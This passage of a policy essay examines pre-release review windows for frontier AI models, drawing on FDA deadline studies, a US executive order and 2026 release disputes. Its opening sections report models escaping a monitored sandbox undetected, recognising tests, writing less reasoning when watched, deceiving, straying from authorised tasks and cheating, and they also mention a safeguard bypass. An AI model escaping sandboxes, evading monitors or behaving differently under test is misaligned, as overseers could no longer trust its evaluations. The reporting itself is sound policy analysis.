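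AISI has found something similar for *monitoring*, in which a second program, usually another AI model, watches what an agent does or reads its chain of thought. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model. It reported on December 2 that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reports the main results.

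One experiment measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models could solve without writing down any working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take 40 minutes. Reviewers use the chain of thought to judge whether a model can't do something dangerous or is holding back, and they learn less from it if the model can do the hard part without writing it down.

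In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without alerting the monitor in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for the earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version without its safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. These are reasons not to treat the 45% as a forecast of what customers will see, but they don't explain the increase over earlier models as well.

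Models can also show *evaluation awareness*, meaning they recognize that they are in a test. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was being tested in its reasoning in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In earlier work on whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked to. Neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage unprompted in those tests, which AISI called its most encouraging finding, but a model that recognizes a test has a reason to behave well in it.

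A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior, but there is some evidence that models also change their behavior. OpenAI found that its agents write much less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. It has also acknowledged that its newer models detect tests more often, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Testers can make tests more realistic, for example by removing inconsistencies in the simulated tools, but this takes time, and each new generation of models may need a more realistic test.

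A longer window allows more test runs, but they don't help much if the model recognizes all of them as tests. Writing about GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says that if later models show fewer signs of misconduct, a traditional pre-release evaluation can't determine whether they have improved or learned to hide it. Testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell the difference.

### The release that OpenAI's tests stopped

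Tests still catch some problems before release. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had not met OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

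This is good evidence that alignment tests still have some value despite evaluation awareness, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed them whether or not it noticed them. The result also fits METR's more hopeful reading of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so openly that METR took some comfort from it. A company that finds and reports clumsy misconduct would probably also notice something worse.

The case doesn't show whether an outside reviewer would have found the same problem in 30 days. OpenAI's staff had complete access, could watch the model in daily use inside the company, and had set the standard that the model failed. An outside team with a secured connection and two weeks might have seen a few odd transcripts and run out of time to follow them up. The developer's own results may therefore be a regulator's most useful evidence, provided the law requires the company to hand over all of them.

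Some outside reviews already rely only on a company's documents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. A review like this fits easily into a short window, but it can only find errors visible in what the company wrote. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR's deeper Frontier Risk Report also drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and information from the companies about how they use AI agents internally. One of the challenges was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

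### Drugs approved just before the deadline

A deadline may also change what reviewers decide. The best evidence comes from the FDA. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge drug companies for reviews, and in return the FDA agreed to decide on most applications by a set date. At first, the deadline was six months after filing for priority drugs and twelve months for others.

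Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effect in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They collected data on all drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved from 1950 through 2005. After the law took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time.

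| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, their odds of withdrawal would be 2 to 98. Odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 10% were withdrawn. The intervals are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn, so the true effect could be slight or very large.

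In a letter to the journal, FDA officials argued that the study had misclassified some drugs and that the agency's own records showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a correction but maintained that the pattern still held. There were so few withdrawals that reclassifying a handful of drugs can change the result, so neither side's first analysis does much to settle the question.

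*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter, Jacqueline Chattopadhyay, Susan Moffitt and Clayton Nall, again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. This time the count included safety alerts as well as withdrawals and severe warnings. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the problems arose because the deadline cut into the last stage of deliberation. The study strengthens the case, but it isn't an independent replication, since Carpenter led both studies.

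The deadlines may not have caused the worse outcomes. Reviewers may finish easy cases early and take until the deadline over doubtful ones, in which case the drugs approved just before the deadline would have turned out worse even without one. The comparison group includes drugs approved after their deadlines, many of which were presumably doubtful too. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

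The drug studies suggest the direction of the effect for AI but not its size, because an FDA reviewer had months to study trials in hundreds or thousands of patients, while an AI tester has weeks and no comparable trial. Deadline pressure would also work differently under default-proceed. A hurried FDA reviewer may approve a drug that deserved another month of review, but a hurried AI regulator could let the window close without making a decision. The drug studies therefore bear most directly on a default-hold rule with performance targets.

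The FDA can extend its review deadline by three months if a company submits a major amendment late in the review. An AI law could similarly allow one extension when testers find something serious near the deadline.

### Two teams and five filings

How much review a system gets before the deadline depends on how many testers the regulator has. Suppose a regulator has two teams, each review takes one team three weeks, and the window is 30 days. In a quiet month, every developer gets a full review with nine days to spare, but if five developers file on the same day, only two can get a full review before the window closes.

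| Filing | Testing starts | Testing would end | Testing done by day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | Day 0 | Day 21 | All 21 days |
| Third and fourth | Day 21 | Day 42 | 9 of 21 days |
| Fifth | Day 42 | Day 63 | None |

Under default-proceed, three of the five models go on sale before their reviews are finished, including one whose review hasn't started. The fifth developer waits 63 days under default-hold, more than twice the official window, even if its model is the safest of the five.

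The regulator could do better by first looking at every model briefly. If each gets one week, the teams finish the first round by day 21 and have 25 team-days left for the models that look worst. But reviewers can find only obvious problems in a week, so this works best if dangerous models show signs of danger early.

The regulator's annual figures would not reveal any of this. Two teams can complete about 34 reviews a year, which seems enough for 30 filings. A team would always be free if the filings arrived evenly, one every 12 days. But if they arrived at random and the teams finished every review they started, the average wait before testing begins would be about a month, according to standard queueing formulas. A third team would cut the wait to about three days. So a regulator needs a good deal of spare capacity, which is hard to defend at budget time because someone will be idle in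 most weeks.

Filings would probably cluster more than random ones, because competitors tend to respond to each other's launches. METR received its first version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025, and AISI started testing Claude Opus 4.5 nine days later. A regulator covering both companies would have received the second model partway through reviewing the first.

### CAISI's budget and the FDA's user fees

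By IFP's count, CAISI has about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year $10 million loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing or contractors. Besides testing new models, those people have to build tests, write standards and study foreign models. If a third of them tested new models in teams of five, CAISI would have just under three teams.

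IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its work and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The president's fiscal 2027 budget requests $27 million. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) reports that Rep. Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write CAISI into law, thinks it likely needs close to $100 million a year. It also quotes the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, who told Obernolte at a hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". None of these figures accounts for a law that would require CAISI to review every frontier model by a deadline.

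Outsiders may have trouble judging how well CAISI copes. In a June letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings.

User fees helped the FDA increase its drug-review staff by 77% in their first eight years. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 GAO report. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.10% of those approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.47% in the eight years after. These figures are compatible with Carpenter's studies, which compared drugs approved at different points before and after their deadlines. Together they suggest that an agency with enough reviewers can work much faster without doing much worse on average, and that the danger lies in the cases still open near the deadline.

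The fees also caused problems. GAO found that the heavy workload contributed to high turnover among reviewers. To collect the fees, the FDA had to maintain its own spending on drug review, which left less for other duties. For the first ten years, Congress barred the agency from spending fee money on monitoring drugs already on sale, although faster reviews made that monitoring more important.

AI developers could afford a similar fee. If 30 filings a year had to cover IFP's full $84 million, each would cost $2.8 million, less than the FDA now charges for a new drug application with clinical data. That is small for a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, and small companies could receive a waiver, as small drug companies do for their first application.

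Keeping the regulator independent of the companies that fund it is harder. The FDA negotiates its performance goals with the drug industry every five years, when the fee law comes up for renewal, so the companies that pay for the reviews also help set the deadlines. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so each would pay a large share of the AI regulator's budget. Congress could weaken their influence by fixing the total in law and dividing it by revenue, so that a company couldn't cut the regulator's income by filing less or threatening to file elsewhere. Hiring testers would still take time, so the fee should start at least a year before the window does.

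## The United States' pre-release review in 2026

In 2026 the federal government began reviewing frontier models before release, although no statute sets a window or gives it power to object. The government relies on an executive order, a framework that the White House keeps private, and its control over exports. The review is still the closest thing to a working window for frontier AI, because companies have held back products while officials tested them.

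The Trump administration had mostly left AI developers alone until Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the pre-release review. In April, Anthropic announced that the model could exploit security flaws at unprecedented speed, and gave access only to a group of companies in a program called Project Glasswing.

### From 90 days to 30

The White House planned to respond with an executive order, which President Trump would sign on May 21 beside the heads of AI companies. The press reported the 90-day figure before the draft leaked, and ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* credits it to Axios. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* later printed the leaked draft in full. Under the draft, developers could voluntarily give the government access for "up to 90 days". SiliconANGLE (2026) described the period as at least 90 days, but the leaked text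 makes 90 days the maximum.

Gold and Holmes report in CNN's *White House postpones executive order on AI* that, according to two people who knew about the talks, some of the companies wanted a shorter period, "such as 14 days". They don't name the companies. That figure is unrelated to the 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in November.

Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the order "could've been a blocker" when the United States was leading China. According to Gizmodo, David Sacks had argued to Trump that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down, and that a voluntary review might later become mandatory. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, lists Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the other opponents and says OpenAI reportedly supported the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026)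 gives a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation".

Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed a version with 30 days instead of 90. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the review voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. It also says that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing. That clause was already in the May draft, word for word, so it wasn't a last-minute concession. The think tank CSIS, in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, calls the shorter period the one notable change and considers it a probable compromise between security officials and people closer to the industry.

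### How the order works

Executive Order 14409 applies to "covered frontier models". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models these are, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. Under the order's text, a model with worrying biology capabilities but only mediocre hacking ability would not be covered.

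With a secret benchmark, developers can't tune a model to score just below the cutoff, but they also can't work out for themselves whether to expect a review, as they could with a compute threshold.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers can use the same model.

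The review period is therefore counted back from a date that the company chooses. If Tamarack, the invented developer, planned to give partners its model on October 31, officials could have it from October 1 at the earliest. Tamarack could also offer them ten days, or none. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the general public would wait longer than the partners, because a wider release usually follows the partner phase. The order sets no limit on that phase.

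The White House order gives officials no power to approve a release, object to it or extend the 30-day review, so a developer may release its model when that period ends, whatever they think of it. On paper this is default-proceed, and the government would have to use some other power to stop a release. The 30-day limit also gives developers little protection, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A company whose review ran to day 45 couldn't sue under it.

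### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The government had already seen the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had worked with federal officials, Britain's AISI and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards.

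At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter, issued under the government's export-control powers, requiring it to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality that fast, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

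The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

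Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the finding. But outsiders could check its claim, whereas the government had given the company only verbal evidence when it acted. If the claim is right, the order kept a model off the market over something attackers could already get elsewhere.

The episode led Anthropic to train a new *classifier*, a smaller program that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. However, it also blocks more harmless coding requests. By Anthropic's account, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the old ones justified a shutdown.

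On June 26 the government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The commitments included assigning staff to help with testing and giving officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Fable came back on July 1. Press accounts put the stoppage at two to three weeks, but Fable's customers were without it for 19 days.

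Export controls are an awkward tool for this purpose because they restrict who may receive a technology. The letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving American citizens, and it became a total ban only because the company couldn't tell which users were citizens. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it can identify American citizens next time, a similar letter would leave the model available to most Americans, including any who wanted to misuse it.

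The controls also affected people who had no part in the dispute. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its loss of access. A rule applied before release avoids this kind of harm, because no customer depends on the model yet.

### GPT-5.6 and the twenty approved companies

The next case involved OpenAI, which had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when the White House offices that handle cybersecurity and science policy asked it to limit the launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

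OpenAI complied and, on June 26, opened the model to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, likewise report that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI's own account, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), is milder, saying only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The difference matters because a government that chooses a company's customers is doing more than testing its product.

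OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", and the company said in its announcement that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. But it also described the step as the strongest path to wider availability within weeks, so it evidently believed that refusing could have meant a longer delay.

CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Altman also talked with the Commerce and Treasury secretaries and said OpenAI had made many changes during the process, according to Fortune (2026). On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

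A White House official rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of July 8, adding that the timing of a release was entirely up to the company. The official's account matches the order's text, but it fits less well with a launch in which OpenAI dropped its own plan at the government's request and waited for officials to finish.

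| Period | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 unavailable to customers | June 12 to July 1 | 19 |
| Mythos 5 stopped until the government approved its return to selected US organizations | June 12 to June 26 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 limited to approved partners | June 26 to July 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 from first government preview to public release | Late May to July 9 | About 44 |

The 44 days don't break the order's 30-day limit, because that limit covers only the time before partners get the model. GPT-5.6 spent about a month in that stage and another 13 days with partners. The public, though, waited all 44 days, nearly 50% longer than the limit.

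The government was responsible for only part of those 13 days. OpenAI gave its own reason for a phased release, saying its tests couldn't capture every way people might misuse the model or combine it with other tools. It had expected to stagger the launch somewhat, but not to need government approval for each customer. Neither OpenAI nor the government has said publicly which flaws the extra testing found, so outsiders can't tell what the wait achieved.

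### The withheld framework

The review still had no settled procedure when GPT-5.6 came out. The order gave officials until August 1 to write one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They met the deadline but did not make the procedure public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 the White House showed the final version to a larger group of companies but didn't let them scan or photograph it. In September Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the participating companies were essentially relying on memory.

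People briefed on the August meeting described some of its contents in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4. A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Several officials share the review, with no single agency running it. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. If those limits apply to the developer's own staff, the review would also delay internal deployment, which the order doesn't mention. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly final models.

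Exempting open models is the framework's oddest feature, because review before release matters most for models whose weights nobody can recall once they are downloaded. The exemption may reflect how hard it would be to keep an open model under these access rules, or a wish to help American open developers compete. Both explanations are guesses, since the framework is unpublished.

The White House has given little explanation for the secrecy. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the government needn't "broadcast" even unclassified information to everyone. The argument for hiding the benchmark and the threshold is stronger, since detailed hacking tests could help attackers. The order classifies the benchmarking process for that or a similar reason. But it doesn't classify the framework, which is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality,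 intellectual property and who gets early access.

The companies that took part in the discussions agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but much of the industry still doesn't know which models it covers. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. That favors them over newcomers, which might learn the rules only after officials take an interest in their models. Even insiders struggle to tell which models count. One source told Axios that the government's definition of a new frontier model amounts to telling companies that they'll know when they are making one.

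De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but objects to how the government does it. For decades, the government published the encryption key lengths that triggered an export license requirement but kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests doing the same for AI, with a public screen so developers know whether to expect a review, and secret tests for the models it flags.

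De Mooy also wants the rules to specify what happens when the review period ends. The release would go ahead by default, and officials who wanted to keep delaying it would have to cite a legal power and give their reasons in writing. The developer could appeal to a different authority.

Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives a hypothetical example in which officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and reject the Democratic National Committee. De Mooy puts the number of organizations with early access at roughly 100, and the government has published no criteria for choosing them. For those left off the list, who gets early access may matter more than how long the review lasts.

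### Releases since August

The next test was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In early August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, so it slowed development and added testing. It told the government voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

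Two days later, and 27 days after the announced slowdown, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations, with paying customers to follow within days. Axios' launch report, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), attributes the delay to OpenAI's own safety testing and mentions no government review. Officials may well have tested the model too, since a benchmark of hacking ability would almost certainly cover Astra.

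The government's role is more visible in Anthropic's next release, on September 1. Fable 5.1 went on general sale, but only selected American organizations could use Mythos 5.1. According to the technology site tbreak, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. This restricted access resembles the partner stage in the executive order but has no announced end, so the 30-day limit is irrelevant to a foreign company that wants Mythos 5.1.

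The August framework also left it unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. AISI had tested Mythos 5 despite similar restrictions, and Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, asks why Anthropic then withheld Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor the British government has explained why.

Both companies released stronger models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The government doesn't publish which models it has reviewed or how long each review took, so the public learns of a wait only when a company discloses it or an official tells a reporter. The June and July waits are known in detail largely because they were controversial.

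### A voluntary check or a license

CSIS called the order "light-touch", and a White House spokeswoman, quoted by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, called it a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security. By contrast, the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes it as the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. All three descriptions date from the order's first days, before Commerce acted against Anthropic.

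Debate then turned to whether companies could really refuse the review. The Center for American Progress thinks they can't, because the action against Anthropic implicitly threatens every later model. HSF Kramer similarly warns, from the standpoint of a company's lawyer, that sudden export controls make it risky to stay out. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the result a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without clear rules.

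The Anthropic case supports this less neatly than it seems to, because the company hadn't refused a review. It had let government testers in before launch, and Commerce still stopped the model over a flaw that someone else reported later. The case shows that taking part does not protect a company, which is arguably worse for a developer planning a launch than a penalty for declining.

OpenAI's behavior is better evidence for the licensing view. Two weeks after a rival lost its best model in an evening, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and the company complied even though it had said it preferred not to. In practice, OpenAI was under a default-hold, without the published standard or way to appeal that a true license would have included.

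Since August, the review has looked more like a voluntary check. OpenAI slowed Astra under its own rules, then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of its own test results. No later case is known in which the government kept a general-release model from the public, though given the secrecy, a quiet request could have gone unreported. On balance, the review is voluntary under the law, but it worked as licensing for GPT-5.6. The government still has the power that was decisive in that case, and companies know it has used it once.

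### The September accord and the December deadlines

On September 29, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. On December 3, Reuters reported the first firm dates. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check.

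These dates concern how the companies run themselves and leave the review largely unchanged. The order still allows up to 30 days of voluntary access and rules out using it as a basis for mandatory licensing. The accord is nonbinding, so it can't add the power to object that the review lacks. That would take an act of Congress, such as one of the three pending bills.

The auditors could still make the review more reliable. The August framework reportedly requires secure storage and access logs while the government has a model, and an auditor inside the company could check both every day. An auditor could also confirm that the company released the version officials had tested. Whether auditors do any of this depends on the January standards and on whether the White House lets them read the framework.

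## What waiting costs and what it buys

Every day in a window gives testers another chance to find a dangerous flaw, but it also keeps a useful product from customers for another day. Testers usually find less on later days because fewer flaws remain, while each day of delay does at least as much harm as the one before. The best window therefore ends when the benefit of another day of testing would be smaller than the harm from the delay.

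### The best length for a window

As in the comparison of defaults, *q* is the chance that a model is dangerous and *H* the harm if it is, so *qH* is the expected harm from releasing it without review. Suppose reviewers find a dangerous flaw at a steady rate of λ per day. If λ is 0.1, they have roughly a 10% chance of finding it on any day they are still looking. The chance that they have missed it after *t* days is e^(−λt), which is about 50% after a week and 5% after 30 days. If each day of delay costs *d*, the expected loss is

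qH × e^(−λt) + d × t

One more day of testing saves about λqH × e^(−λt), so waiting pays as long as that is more than *d*. Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives

best window = (1/λ) × ln(λqH/d)

With λ at 0.1 and *d* at 1, the best window is about 30 days if *qH* is 200 and about 7 days if *qH* is 20. If *qH* is below 10, even the first day of waiting loses more than it saves.

| Window | Expected loss if *qH* = 200 | Expected loss if *qH* = 20 |
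|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 |
| 7 days | 106 | 17 |
| 14 days | 63 | 19 |
| 30 days | 40 | 31 |
| 90 days | 90 | 90 |

For the safer model, a 30-day window is worse than no review, even though it catches 95% of dangerous flaws. The main argument for review tiers is that no single window length suits both models.

Slower reviewers need a longer window, but only up to a point. With *qH* at 200, halving λ to 0.05 lengthens the best window to 46 days, and cutting λ to 0.01 lengthens it to 69. At 0.005 the best window is zero, because the reviewers find too little to justify waiting.

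Flaws that tests can't reveal also shorten the best window. If half the expected harm comes from models that recognize every test and behave well during it, the best window falls from 30 days to 23, and the expected loss rises from 40 to 133. Fear of hidden misbehavior is a good reason to develop better tests or hold a model back altogether, but not to run the same tests for longer.

### Inputs that nobody knows

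People's estimates of *q*, the chance of danger, differ too much for the formula to settle how long the window should be. With a harm of 1,000, a daily cost of 0.02 and λ still at 0.1, the best window is 39 days if *q* is 1%, 16 days if it is 0.1%, and zero if it is 0.01%.

Some estimates are much higher. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who favor slowing down, uses the example of a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover if companies automate their research at full speed. Many people in the industry would put the chance close to zero. Tests can't yet settle the disagreement because, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, self-improvement, or even help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

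The detection rate is the easiest input to measure. A regulator could record the day testers found each serious flaw, and any flaws outsiders found after release. If testers were still finding serious flaws on day 25, a 14-day window would be too short.

The loss from each day of waiting is harder to measure than it looks. A company knows roughly what it loses in sales, but some of those sales go to a rival, so the loss to society is smaller. However, the company's figure leaves out most of what customers lose by waiting, such as a medical discovery that comes a month later.

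Investors didn't seem to find Anthropic's recent waits expensive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026) dates the company's stock market listing to November 19, 11 days before it announced the waits. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the shares had dipped below their offer price the week before and may have been recovering.

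### Gains and losses from faster drug approval

Economists have tried to measure both sides of this trade-off for medicines. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated what the public gained and lost when user fees let the FDA approve drugs sooner. They used drug sales to infer how much new medicines were worth to patients and producers, then calculated the value of getting them earlier.

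| Effect of faster approval | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Gain to producers | $7–11 billion |
| Gain to consumers | $7–20 billion |
| Total gain, expressed as years of life | 140,000–310,000 |
| Years of life lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons | At most 56,000 |

The lowest estimate of the gain is 2.5 times the highest estimate of the loss, 56,000, which Philipson and colleagues called an extreme upper bound.

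However, they did not count patients who lived longer. Dividing the total gain by the years of life gives $100,000 a year at both ends of the range, so the years are just the dollar figures converted at a fixed price. If patients and insurers paid for new drugs that worked no better than old ones, the health gain was smaller than estimated. The estimate of harm covers only drugs that companies withdrew, but some harmful drugs stay on sale.

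The study supports hiring reviewers more than it supports shortening the window. In the formula, more reviewers mean a higher λ. Doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2, with *qH* at 200, cuts the best window from 30 days to 18 and the expected loss from 40 to 23. Shortening the window to 18 days without hiring anyone raises the loss to about 51. The studies of drugs approved just before a deadline support the same conclusion.

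The comparison with AI fails for the most extreme harms. A bad drug harms the people who take it until the maker withdraws it, and the FDA has approved enough drugs for researchers to average the harms and benefits across them. A single AI catastrophe could outweigh the gains from every earlier release, and it wouldn't appear in any data collected before it happened.

### Thirty days on the scale of AI progress

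The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, the research organization that maintains it, calculated in September 2026 that the best model's score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a wait is worth this much progress:

| Wait | Points |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.5 |
| 30 days | 1.2 |
| 90 days | 3.5 |
| 9 months | 10.5 |

For comparison, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, or roughly 5 to 9 points at the same pace.

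How much these points matter depends on whether the wait covers only release or also the company's own use of the model. If it covers only release, research continues and customers get every model 30 days late, so they stay about 1.2 points behind where they would have been, however many years the rule lasts. This kind of wait also widens the gap between the company and the public, because the company can work with each new model before the public sees it.

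If a wait also freezes internal use, its effects add up. Four 30-day freezes would take up about a third of the year. If research stopped completely during the freezes, the frontier would rise about 9.4 points a year instead of 14. After three years it would be nearly 14 points lower than without them, or about a year of progress behind.

Research could continue during the wait, because staff could still use the previous model. If the new model would have made them 1.25 times as fast, they lose the equivalent of 24 of the 120 days, or about 0.9 points a year. That is a fifth of the loss from a complete stop.

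The number of freezes matters as much as their length. If a developer introduced models at the pace of Anthropic's three internal models between August and November 2026, it would have nine freezes a year, totaling 270 days. Developers would probably save up their improvements for fewer, larger upgrades, which are harder to review and more likely to surprise people. A rule that freezes internal use should therefore exempt small upgrades.

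### The case for speed

The Trump administration's main argument against burdens on AI developers is the race with China. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces this position through the AI Action Plan of July 2025, an executive order that December and the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026. Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

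A wait before release doesn't use up the American lead in research, because research continues in the meantime, but freezes can. The harshest version, which stops all research for 120 days a year, would use up a four-month lead in one year and an eight-month lead in two if China kept its pace. China might slow down, though. The AI Futures Project argues that much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

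The group also points out that American companies can't yet keep their models safe from foreign spies, so going faster may just give China a better model to steal. These are estimates from people who favor slowing down, and nobody can test the one-year figure without halting. Still, they are a good answer to the claim that any delay gives China the lead.

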